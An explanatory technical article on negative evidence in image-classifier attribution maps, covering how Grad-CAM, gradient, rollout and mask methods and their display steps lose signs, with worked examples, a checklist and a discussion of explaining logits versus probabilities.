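# Negative evidence in attribution maps: finding and testing the pixels that count against a predicted class

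## What it means for a pixel to count against a class

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. An attribution map gives each pixel or patch a number for its share in the score of one class, the target class. People usually display the map as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks what pushes the score up and blue marks what pushes it down. A map that keeps both colours is a signed map. The blue is supposed to mark negative evidence, meaning parts of the image whose presence lowers the score. Many published maps have no blue at all. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that most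 existing methods concentrate on the regions that help a class and often overlook those that hurt it.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used their method BiCAM to compute signed maps for a photograph of an elephant beside a zebra. With "tusker" as the target class, the elephant came out red and the zebra blue, and with "zebra" as the target class the colours swapped. This is one picture, chosen to illustrate a method, and a classifier need not behave this way. The zebra could have no effect on the score for "elephant", or even raise it, since the two animals often share a savanna.

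### The working vocabulary

The classifier's raw score for a class is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit $z$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and assigns the photograph logits of 3.0 for "elephant", 2.9 for "zebra" and 0.0 for "ox". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. The denominator of each probability sums over all three classes, so raising the "zebra" logit lowers the probability of "elephant", whatever the elephant looks like.

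An ordinary classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing it with something such as black, grey, a blur or generated content. The replacement is called the baseline, and the effect of removing a pixel is always relative to it.

A map is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model does when the image changes. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the map is to a human reader. It is also harder to check because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every measure of faithfulness is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions.

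The best-known proxies for images are the deletion and insertion tests introduced in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test removes pixels in order, highest attribution first, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. A small area is good because the probability should collapse early. The insertion test adds pixels to a baseline image in the same order, and a large area is good. Researchers still rank methods this way. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an insertion–deletion "frontier" occupied by the leading methods, and *Soft-CAM* (2025) uses the area under a deletion curve to measure faithfulness on medical images. However, *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu et al., 2026) warns that masking can distort the behaviour being tested.

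### Three meanings of "negative"

When a map for "elephant" colours a zebra blue, the colour has at least three possible interpretations, which sometimes differ even in sign.

The plainest reading is about removal: cover the zebra, and the score for "elephant" goes up. The attribution of a region $R$ is then the score $S$ of the full image minus the score with the region at its baseline,

$$A(R) = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } R \text{ at baseline}),$$

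and a region that holds the score down gets a negative number. Ancona and colleagues use this difference, one pixel at a time and with zero as the baseline, as a benchmark for other methods. They also have evidence that such pixels exist. When they removed pixels one by one from the image of a handwritten digit, taking out the negative evidence made the output for the target class rise. A region whose removal leaves the score almost unchanged is a neutral region, which is a different thing from a negative one, though a map without blue shows both as blank.

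Many maps are instead computed from gradients, where a negative value usually means that the score would drop if the pixel moved slightly further from the baseline in its present direction. Su and Luo state that their negative values have this meaning, "rather than strict counterfactual absence". The zebra is blue in their map, but that doesn't establish that covering it would raise the score for "elephant". Finding out would require covering the zebra and measuring the score.

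Removing a pixel and changing it slightly can give attributions of opposite sign, even when the score depends on that pixel alone. Suppose the score depends on the pixel's brightness as $S(x) = 6x - 5x^2$, the pixel has brightness 0.8, and the baseline is black, $x = 0$. Turning the pixel black lowers the score from 1.6 to 0, so removal gives an attribution of +1.6. The slope at 0.8 is −2, so slope times brightness, a common gradient attribution, gives −1.6. Both values are correct because the pixel is somewhat too bright for the class but still gives a much higher score than a black one.

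The investment example in Ancona and colleagues makes the same point about size. Capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The second has a slope almost ten times as large, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But the first produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) concludes that plain gradients measure sensitivity and are unsuitable for measuring a feature's individual effect on a prediction.

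The sign of a plain gradient can also mislead. As the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains, it shows how the class score would change if the pixel's colour values increased. Suppose a black stripe on the zebra has a negative gradient for "elephant". Brightening the stripe would lower the elephant score, so against a grey baseline its present darkness is, if anything, helping. The method accounts for the direction in which a pixel differs from the baseline only when it multiplies the gradient by that difference.

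The remaining reading is about competition. The zebra raises the logit for "zebra", softmax divides by a larger total, and "elephant" loses probability even if its own logit has not moved. Here is the made-up photograph again, with three imaginary classifiers that agree on the full picture and differ once somebody covers the zebra:

| Image | Logit "elephant" | Logit "zebra" | Logit "ox" | Probability of "elephant" |
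|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph, all three classifiers | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Zebra covered, classifier A | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.91 |
| Zebra covered, classifier B | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Zebra covered, classifier C | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.86 |

For classifier A, the zebra has no effect on the "elephant" logit and lowers the probability of "elephant" only by raising the rival class's logit. For B, it also lowers the "elephant" logit. For C, it raises the "elephant" logit, perhaps because it helps to indicate a savanna, but still lowers the probability. Removing the zebra raises the probability sharply in all three cases, so the probability alone can't distinguish them. The supplement to *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* sorts regions into positive, negative and neutral by how masking them changes the model's confidence. This is a removal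 test, but where the confidence is a softmax probability, its "negative" category includes A, B and C without distinguishing them.

(For classifier A one could do without a signed map. An all-positive map for "zebra" would already show the region responsible. For B that does not work, because a map of what helps "zebra" contains no information about whether the same region also lowers the logit for "elephant".)

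Users usually have removal in mind. "The zebra counts against the elephant" sounds like a claim about the zebra's presence, and the natural way to check it is to remove the zebra. Ancona and colleagues hold that people usually want an explanation method to show the effect of a feature's presence, though they offer this as a judgement rather than a finding about users. The small-change reading suits a different task, altering an image slightly to get a different output, as people do when they build adversarial examples. Competition is harder to set aside, because a user who sees only the probability and wonders why it is low is asking about both removal and competition, probably without noticing.

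### Features that are absent

"Negative" has another use in this literature, with almost the opposite meaning. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes the term "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology, where it means a factor whose absence is necessary for the conclusion. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, most likely has flu rather than pneumonia, and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives. In the paper's image example, adding a small horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 changes the classifier's output to 5, so the absence of that line is part of why the classifier labels the digit a 3.

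Their method looks for the smallest addition to the blank parts of an image that makes another class score higher than the original one. Penalties keep the addition small and confined to few pixels, and an optional autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, keeps the result from looking like noise. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that this amounts to computing a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that changes the output.

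The zebra's presence in the photograph possibly counts against "elephant", which would make it negative evidence. The absence of stripes on the elephant's flank counts for "elephant", so the missing stripes are a pertinent negative. Dhurandhar and colleagues insist on the difference, because a pertinent negative supports the prediction, while a negatively relevant feature by definition does not.

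A pixel map has no natural place for the missing stripes. Each pixel on the flank has one number, and that number has to score the grey skin. The flank also lacks spots, feathers and a saddle, and a single number can't show which absence matters. Handwritten digits are easier because a blank pixel plainly means "no ink", so one can draw the missing line in another colour over the black background, as Dhurandhar and colleagues do. For colour images, they suggest treating the most common pixel value as the absence of signal, which seems hard to justify for a photograph with sky, grass and two animals.

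An ordinary attribution map can still reflect what is absent from an image. Ancona and colleagues show a map for a handwritten 0, made with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. The map has high positive values on the background in the middle of the digit, where the lack of strokes may well be a clue in favour of 0. A reader cannot tell from the map alone whether something in that spot helps the class or whether the absence of anything there does.

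### What a map without negative values cannot explain

Negative evidence matters when people ask why a classifier is not more confident. It can probably be left out when they ask only why an input belongs to a class. Dhurandhar and colleagues believe that people asking that question mainly want the evidence in favour, and that information that devalues the hypothesis is interesting but "of secondary importance".

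Some attribution methods are complete, which *Saliency Maps* defines to mean that the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the prediction for the image and the prediction for the baseline. For example, if "elephant" has a probability of 0.5 in the photograph and close to 0 at the baseline, a complete map might give the elephant +0.8, the grass +0.1 and the zebra −0.4, which add up to 0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves a map that adds up to 0.9. This could also be the map of a second photograph with the same elephant and grass but no zebra, for which the classifier's probability is 0.9. The two photographs would then have identical maps even though their predictions differ greatly.

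Taking absolute values would not fix this, because the shares would then add up to 1.3 and the zebra would appear to contribute half as much as the elephant. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) makes the general point that the size of a response measures how much a model reacts to a change, not whether the response supports or opposes the final difference.

When a classifier is wrong, we also need to explain why the correct class lost. Suppose the correct label for a photograph is "elephant" but the classifier predicts "zebra". A positive map for "zebra" may highlight the stripes, and a positive map for "elephant" may highlight the trunk and ears. Both look reasonable, but neither shows which regions lowered the logit for "elephant". *Saliency Maps* gives a real example, in which a network classified an octopus as an eel with a probability of 70%. One of the maps for "eel" highlights mostly the animal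 itself, which helps a little to explain the prediction but doesn't show why "octopus" lost. According to *Less is More* (2025), attribution methods sometimes highlight regions that lower the model's response to the correct class, and they do so more often or more severely when the prediction is wrong. A map with only one colour makes these regions look like evidence for the class.

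## Where the negative values are lost: checking the method and its display

Negative values can be lost while a method computes its map, or later, when someone prepares the map for display. Checking the array of numbers behind the heatmap helps to distinguish the two. If the array has values below zero but the heatmap has no blue, the display removed them. If the array has none, either the image contained no negative evidence or the method discarded it, in which case changing the colours won't recover it.

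To see what the common operations do, suppose a signed map gives +3 to a region that helps the class, 0 to a neutral region and −2 to a region that counts against it.

| Operation | Helpful region | Neutral region | Harmful region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Clipping at zero | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Squaring | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Min-max scaling | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Division by the largest absolute value | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |

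Clipping makes the harmful region look neutral. Taking absolute values or squaring makes it look helpful, though less helpful than the first region. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, which here is 5. This keeps the regions in order, but the neutral region now has a value of 0.4 and the harmful one has a value of 0, which most readers would take to mean "no effect". Someone who kept the original minimum and maximum could undo the min-max scaling, but nobody can undo clipping, absolute values or squaring from the map alone.

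### Inside the method

Plain gradient maps lose the sign in their last step. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes the gradient $w$ of the class score for every colour value in the image, then gives each pixel the largest magnitude among its colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel with gradients of +0.2, −0.9 and +0.1 for red, green and blue gets 0.9, and the map doesn't show that this came from a negative number. Taking the absolute value makes sense if the purpose is to find sensitive pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a large magnitude marks a place where a small change would most change the prediction, and the direction of that change hardly matters for finding such places. Ancona and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether evidence is positive or negative. Removing the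 absolute value is easy, but this restores the sign of a plain gradient, whose meaning depends on whether the pixel would get brighter or darker.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map $F_k$ by the average gradient of the class logit $z$ over its $n$ positions $p$, add up the weighted maps and clip the result:

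$$g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z}{\partial F_k(p)}, \qquad \text{map}(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_k\,F_k(p)\Big)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they want only the features with a positive influence on the class, and because negative pixels "are likely to belong to other categories in the image". That is a good reason for removing the negative values if the goal is to find an object, but also for keeping them if somebody wants to know which other object lowered the score. Ten years later, *Introduction to Computer Vision* still teaches the method with the ReLU as its final step.

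Deleting that ReLU restores the signs only if the rest of the code has kept them. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) points out that some implementations named "Grad-CAM" use only the positive gradients to compute the weights, so the weights can't be negative. The feature maps usually contain no negative numbers either, because they have already passed through a ReLU. In that case the weighted sum can't be negative, and the final ReLU has nothing to remove. A user who deletes it will get the same map and might wrongly conclude that the image contains no negative evidence.

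Grad-CAM can also return a blank map. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) traces this to the averaging of gradients, which can give a feature map a negative weight even though some of its positions support the class. For example, a single feature map might have values 2, 1 and 0 at three positions, with gradients of +0.3, −0.6 and −0.6. The average gradient is −0.3, so the weighted map is −0.6, −0.3 and 0, and the ReLU sets every position to zero, including the first, where the gradient was positive. A blank Grad-CAM map may therefore hide evidence against the class, evidence for it, or both.

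As guided backpropagation works back from the class score to the pixels, it discards negative gradients at every layer and passes positive ones only through active units. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) defends discarding the negative values by arguing that an image lacks many more features than it contains, so evidence about absent features makes little sense in a map of what influenced the output. The resulting maps are mostly black and much clearer than the raw gradient. But the rule also discards some support for the class. If an internal unit lowers the score for "elephant" and a pixel reduces that unit's activation, the pixel raises the "elephant" score, but guided backpropagation drops this contribution at the unit because the gradient there is negative.

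In Deep Taylor Decomposition, a good map has no negative values by definition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from a function $f(x)$ that is never negative and measures how much of an object an image contains. They want the pixel values to add up to $f(x)$ and each value to be zero or more. The second requirement, they write, amounts to assuming that the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence". Together the two requirements guarantee that every pixel value is zero whenever $f(x)$ is zero. Without the second, an image that doesn't contain the object could get a map with positive and negative patches that cancel out.

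This assumption is harder to detect afterwards than clipping. In the earlier example, with +0.8 for the elephant, +0.1 for the grass and −0.4 for the zebra, clipping raises the total from 0.5 to 0.9, and anyone who compares the total with the prediction will notice. A map that meets both of Montavon and colleagues' requirements might give 0.45, 0.05 and 0, and its total is correct. The zebra's effect has gone into a smaller share for the elephant. Montavon and colleagues themselves note that very different maps can meet both requirements, including one that spreads the score evenly over every pixel. (Their method passes the score back through the network layer by layer. So does the wider family of layer-wise relevance propagation, and some of its rules do keep signs.)

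For transformers, the method most likely to have lost the negative values is attention rollout. *Multi-Head Explainer* (Sun and Liò, 2025) describes it as a way to model the flow of information through the network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and in every layer each patch collects information from the others in proportions called attention weights. These weights come out of a softmax, so none of them is negative. Rollout multiplies the matrices of attention weights from successive layers, usually after adding an identity matrix to account for connections that skip a layer. None of these matrices has negative entries, so their product has none either. The network may well collect information from the zebra patches and then use it to lower the logit for "elephant", but rollout measures only how much information is collected. The calculation also doesn't depend on the class,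 so "elephant" and "zebra" get the same map.

Optimised masks have a limited range for a different reason. Here an algorithm searches for a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and blends the image $x$ with a baseline $b$:

$$\tilde{x} = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot b$$

A typical search tries to preserve the class score while keeping as little of the image as possible. It keeps helpful pixels because the score needs them. It drops neutral pixels because they cost something and contribute nothing, and it drops harmful pixels because the score is better without them. Both end up at 0. The search has in effect found the harmful pixels, but a mask value is the fraction of a pixel to keep, and that fraction can't go below zero. (RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the class probability, also never goes below zero.)

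### After the method

A method that keeps signs usually produces one number per channel at each location, and these numbers have to be combined. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) gives a small example in which the way they are combined changes which location matters more. One location has channel values of 1 and −1, and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding them gives 0 and 0.8, so the second location matters more. Adding absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, and adding only the positive parts gives 1 and 0.8, so in both cases the first location matters more. The example uses internal channels, but the arithmetic is the same for red, green and blue. Of these options, only the plain sum can be negative, and Montavon and colleagues use it for colour channels. Its drawback is that opposite values cancel, so the location with 1 and −1 looks neutral although both of its channels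 matter.

The next step to check is scaling. Class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises, takes the feature map for a class just before the network averages it into a logit. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of scaling this map to the range from 0 to 1. One clips the negative values and divides by the maximum, and the other is min-max scaling. After clipping, a zero in the finished map can mean that the original value was negative, while after min-max scaling it means that the value was the lowest in the image. A zero does not mean that the model is insensitive to that location in either case.

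The error is easy to make. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) min-max scales its saliency maps, multiplies them by 255, and treats 255 as maximum importance and 0 as none. This is harmless if a ReLU has already clipped the map and at least one location is at zero, but it is wrong for a signed map. The three regions from the table would get 255, 102 and 0, so the region that lowers the score would appear to have no importance.

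Kim, Choe and colleagues also raise a problem that arises before any scaling. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to the feature maps of all classes changes the CAM values but leaves every probability unchanged. If the constant is 2, the values +3, 0 and −2 become +5, +2 and 0, and the map no longer shows any negative evidence, although the model's predictions are identical. The zero point of such a map is therefore partly an accident of training, even when no values have been clipped.

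The last place to look is the plotting code. A signed map needs a colour scale with two colours and a neutral one between them at zero. Dividing the map by its largest absolute value keeps zero at the neutral colour, if the scale runs from −1 to 1. Min-max scaling can shift zero away from the neutral colour. If it puts zero at 0.4, for example, a scale from blue through white to red colours neutral regions faintly blue, so the plot shows negative evidence where there is none.

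The colours can also mean the opposite of what a reader expects. In the occlusion maps that Selvaraju and colleagues made by covering one patch at a time, blue marks regions that support the class and red marks regions where covering the image raised the score. They think the red regions may indicate "other confusing classes". Ancona and colleagues use red and blue the other way round.

Software libraries such as LIME, SHAP and Captum make some of these choices for the user, and their defaults can change with a new release. In any release, the user can test the plotting step by giving it an artificial map with one block of +3, one of 0 and one of −2. If the −2 block looks the same as the 0 block, the code clips negative values. If the −2 block looks like a paler version of the +3 block, the code takes absolute values. If the 0 block gets an intermediate shade on a one-colour scale, the code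 has applied min-max scaling.

### Is the map better without the signs?

Measurements support using a ReLU to drop negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM finds objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the largest connected bright region of each map. The box or the class was wrong for 59.65% of the images with the ReLU and for 74.98% without it. Their explanation is that negative values indicate confusion between several classes in the same picture, so suppressing them improves localisation.

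The 15-point gap is probably not all due to the negative values. To draw the box, Selvaraju and colleagues keep the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum. Zeros and negative numbers both fall below that threshold, so under this rule alone the ReLU should hardly affect the box. Min-max scaling before the threshold would explain a much larger effect, and Kim, Choe and colleagues cite the Grad-CAM paper as the source of that scaling. In an unclipped map, the scaling would raise the neutral region in the table to 0.4, well above the threshold, and the box would grow to include parts of the image that have no effect. If this happened, much of the gap came from the scaling shifting zero to a higher value.

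Another result from the same experiment suggests that localisation is a poor guide to whether signs matter. Taking the absolute value of each gradient, so that negative gradients count as positive ones, lowered the error a little further, to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt this variant. They thought the maps looked slightly worse, and noted that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test can't fully measure whether a map distinguishes between classes.

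*Grad-CAM++* (2017), a variant of Grad-CAM meant to localise objects better, uses only positive gradients in its weights and tests that choice on 2,510 images from the Pascal VOC collection. A version that used gradients of both signs did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM, which, as Selvaraju and colleagues define it, also averages gradients of both signs. The result therefore supports using only positive gradients within the weighting scheme of *Grad-CAM++*, but is little evidence about signed gradients elsewhere.

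More recent designers often want to reduce noise. Sun and Liò argue that early layers tend to highlight background by mistake, because those layers carry little information about what the image shows. Their method has a parameter that sets the weight of negative contributions, and lowering it gives sharper maps.

The most direct comparison of signed and clamped maps comes from Kim, Han and Kwak. For every location in the network's last feature grid, their method computes a score for the target class and subtracts the average score over all classes. It then either keeps the signed result or clamps it at zero, before tracing it back to the pixels. They tested both versions with two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on 752 ImageNet images with known object outlines:

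| Network and version | Pointing game | Localisation | Sparseness | Fidelity | Stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, signed | .920 | .404 | .748 | .071 | .104 |
| VGG16, clamped | .925 | .561 | .788 | .069 | .099 |
| ResNet50, signed | .958 | .439 | .629 | .078 | .100 |
| ResNet50, clamped | .953 | .576 | .724 | .082 | .104 |

The versions score almost equally on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest value lies on the object, and on stability, which measures how much the map changes when noise is added to the image. Clamping clearly improves sparseness (how concentrated the map is in a few pixels) and localisation (the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's outline). Kim, Han and Kwak prefer the clamped version for these reasons, and their choice is reasonable for a map meant to show only positive evidence.

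The localisation measure does not count negative relevance, so clipping the finished map could not have changed its value. The gain must come from clamping the scores earlier, before the method traces them back to the pixels. Without clamping, a negative score can be multiplied by a negative share and give a pixel a positive value, possibly outside the object. Subtracting the class average also contributes to the gain. Without this subtraction, the signed maps had localisation values of .490 and .507, better than the signed maps in the table but worse than the clamped ones.

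Fidelity is the measure most relevant to signs. It repeatedly sets 200 random pixels to zero and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of those pixels' attributions. Clamping makes fidelity slightly worse for VGG16 and slightly better for ResNet50, but the correlation is weak either way, at about .08. At the usual image size, 200 scattered pixels are 0.4% of the picture, far too few to cover a rival object.

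In Kim, Han and Kwak's illustrations, the signed map for a photograph of a cat and a dog can mark the competing animal as counter-evidence, while the clamped map leaves it blank. One of their experiments also suggests that negative contributions inside a network are real. They added internal features back to ResNet50 in order of attribution and measured how strongly a later feature responded. With only the positively attributed features restored, the response sometimes exceeded its normal level, and it returned to normal once the negatively attributed ones were added.

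The main evidence against assuming that whole images contain no negative evidence comes from Ancona and colleagues, who report that this assumption, which underlies Deep Taylor Decomposition, did not hold for their tasks. They removed random sets of input features and compared the change in the output with the sum of the features' signed attributions. The correlation was close to one for at least some set sizes. This is indirect evidence, since a good correlation doesn't require many negative values. Their experiment with the handwritten digit is more convincing, because removing negative evidence raised the output. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign. Dropping the signs of such a map may discard mostly noise, but the photograph may still contain evidence against the class, which is a reason to look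 for a better signed method.

### A checklist for a given map

1. Find the smallest value in the array before any scaling or plotting. If it is below zero, the method keeps at least some signs, and only steps 4 to 6 remain.
2. If it is zero or more, look in the method's formula for an absolute value, a square, a ReLU, a product of attention matrices or a mask between 0 and 1. Any of these at the end of the calculation means that the map cannot show negative evidence.
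3. Read the code as well as the paper, because an implementation may clip gradients at an earlier step. Then run it on a few dozen images that contain two competing objects. If no value ever falls below zero, something is probably removing them.
4. Check how the code combines colour channels. Only a signed sum or average can stay negative, and it can also cancel.
5. Check that the scaling leaves zero at zero.
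6. Plot the artificial map with +3, 0 and −2, and confirm that the three blocks get three different colours, with the neutral colour on 0.

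## Choosing the score and the reference: against what, and compared with what

The sign of a region's attribution depends on which score the method explains, so even a map that keeps its negative values can give a region the opposite sign from the one the user needs. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant in front of dry grass. With the grass covered, a classifier's logits are 2 for "elephant", 1 for "zebra" and 0 for "ox", and the probability of "elephant" is 0.665. Uncovering the grass adds 0.5 to the "elephant" logit and 1.5 to the "zebra" logit, perhaps because most zebras in the training photographs stood in such grass. Both logits are now 2.5, and the probability of "elephant" falls to 0.480. The grass therefore has an attribution of +0.5 if the score is the "elephant" logit and −0.185 if the score is the probability.

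### When the logit rises and the probability falls

The general condition is easiest to derive from the odds of the target class $t$, which are its probability divided by the combined probability of its rivals. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ without the patch, softmax gives

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

Let $D_k$ be the amount by which the patch changes the logit of class $k$. Adding the patch multiplies each exponential by $e^{D_k}$, so dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

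$$\frac{\text{odds with the patch}}{\text{odds without it}} = \frac{e^{D_t}}{\sum_{k \neq t} q_k\, e^{D_k}}, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $q_k$ is class $k$'s share of the rivals' probability without the patch. Odds and probability rise and fall together, so the probability of the target class falls exactly when $e^{D_t}$ is smaller than the weighted average of $e^{D_k}$ over the rivals. In the example, "zebra" has 73.1% of the rivals' probability and "ox" has 26.9%. The weighted average is 0.731 × 4.48 + 0.269 × 1 = 3.55, well above $e^{0.5}$ = 1.65.

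Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call a feature a "weak positive contributor" when $e^{D_t}$ lies between 1 and this average. Such a feature raises the target's logit, but they prove that its attribution for the final prediction is negative. Likewise, for Classifier C in the first section, the zebra raised the "elephant" logit but lowered the probability. By the same inequality, a patch that lowers the "elephant" logit by 0.5 and both rival logits by 1.5 raises the probability of "elephant".

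Because the condition averages exponentials, one rival that gains a lot can outweigh others that lose. Suppose two rivals have equal shares, and a patch adds 0.5 to the target's logit, adds 1.5 to one rival's and subtracts 0.9 from the other's. The rivals' logits rise by only 0.3 on average, but the average of their exponentials is 2.44, compared with 1.65 for the target, so the target's probability falls.

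Blue patches on the target object are therefore not necessarily mistakes. Cai and colleagues make this point about the maps they computed, including one of a handwritten 7 in which the negative pixels form a 1. Their proof assumes that a feature can be removed perfectly. In practice, both the logit changes and the rivals' shares depend on the baseline.

### The logit has no fixed zero

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as the previous section explained, but it can reverse the sign of a logit attribution. A second classifier might match the one above except that it subtracts 1 from all three logits whenever the grass is visible. The grass then changes the logits by −0.5, +0.5 and −1. The probability of "elephant" is still 0.665 without the grass and 0.480 with it, but the grass's attribution for the "elephant" logit is now −0.5 instead of +0.5.

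*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows more generally that adding the same function of the image to all logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that subtracting a large enough constant from the last-layer weights of every class turns positive contributions in a class activation map negative. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered by adding a term to all logits that depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps meant to locate a soccer ball became badly distorted when computed from the logits, but did not change when computed from the probabilities.

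Those networks are deliberate constructions. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, warn that ordinary training could also produce two networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. This is possible, but one of their formulas suggests that the problem is usually milder. The derivative of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average, over all classes, of the last-layer weights attached to a feature. That average usually starts close to zero, so a logit from such a network is already close to a comparison with the average class, and its sign is meaningful. Other optimisers may not keep the average exactly constant.

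Oh and Noh propose a more direct solution. They freeze the trained network, add a copy of its final classification stage, and train the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Each logit passes through its own sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a shift shared by all classes no longer cancels out. A feature with a negative weight lowers the class score regardless of the other classes. However, their maps contain no negative evidence, because they set negative weights to zero before drawing the maps. Without that step, the map would be signed, but it would describe the new copy rather than the softmax stage that made the prediction.

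### Explaining the probability

The gradient of the probability already includes the competition between classes. Rearranging the formula that Lerma and Lucas derive gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right]$$

The bracket contains the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients, where each rival's weight is its current share of the remaining probability. A feature that raises all logits equally therefore gets a score of zero. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call this the weighted contrast and show that, for plain gradients and several related methods, it is equivalent to explaining the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) has a corresponding theorem for Grad-CAM before its ReLU. For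 small changes, $e^D$ is roughly $1 + D$, and the condition for the probability to fall reduces to the bracket being negative.

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ shrinks toward zero as the classifier becomes more confident, from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.001 at 0.999. In a single gradient map it scales every pixel's value equally, so it doesn't change the signs, but the values can become too small to compute reliably. Methods that average gradients over several versions of an image give little weight to the versions on which the classifier is confident.

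Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for Grad-CAM, which is prone to vanishing gradients. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor $p_t$ from the gradient and leaves $1-p_t$. They could barely see a difference for Grad-CAM, as expected, because dividing a whole map by $p_t$ has no effect once the map is scaled for display.

The logarithm of the odds removes both factors:

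$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the log-odds is exactly the bracket above. The log-odds also suit removal, because they rise and fall with the probability but don't flatten out near 0 or 1. If uncovering a region lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, the attribution is −0.0009 on the probability scale, which would be invisible on most maps, and −2.3 on the log-odds scale.

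*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports results that conflict with Lerma and Lucas's advice. In its tests, Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Neither source settles which score gives better signs, because Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from theory and the benchmark takes absolute values for its plain gradient methods.

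Wang and Wang tested the negative values directly. In one example, a bird classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for the correct class. They computed Grad-CAM maps for "albatross" without the final ReLU and blurred the pixels with negative values, which should make "albatross" more likely. The probability of "albatross" fell to 0.013 when they used the map for the logit, but rose to 0.835 when they used the map for the probability.

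They then ran a larger test on five collections of similar-looking classes (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars), using images where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. This time they kept only the pixels with negative values for a class and blurred the rest, which should make that class less likely relative to the other leading class. These are the results for the birds with Grad-CAM:

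| Class explained | Relative probability, full image | Only negative pixels of the logit map | Only negative pixels of the probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Second most likely class | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |

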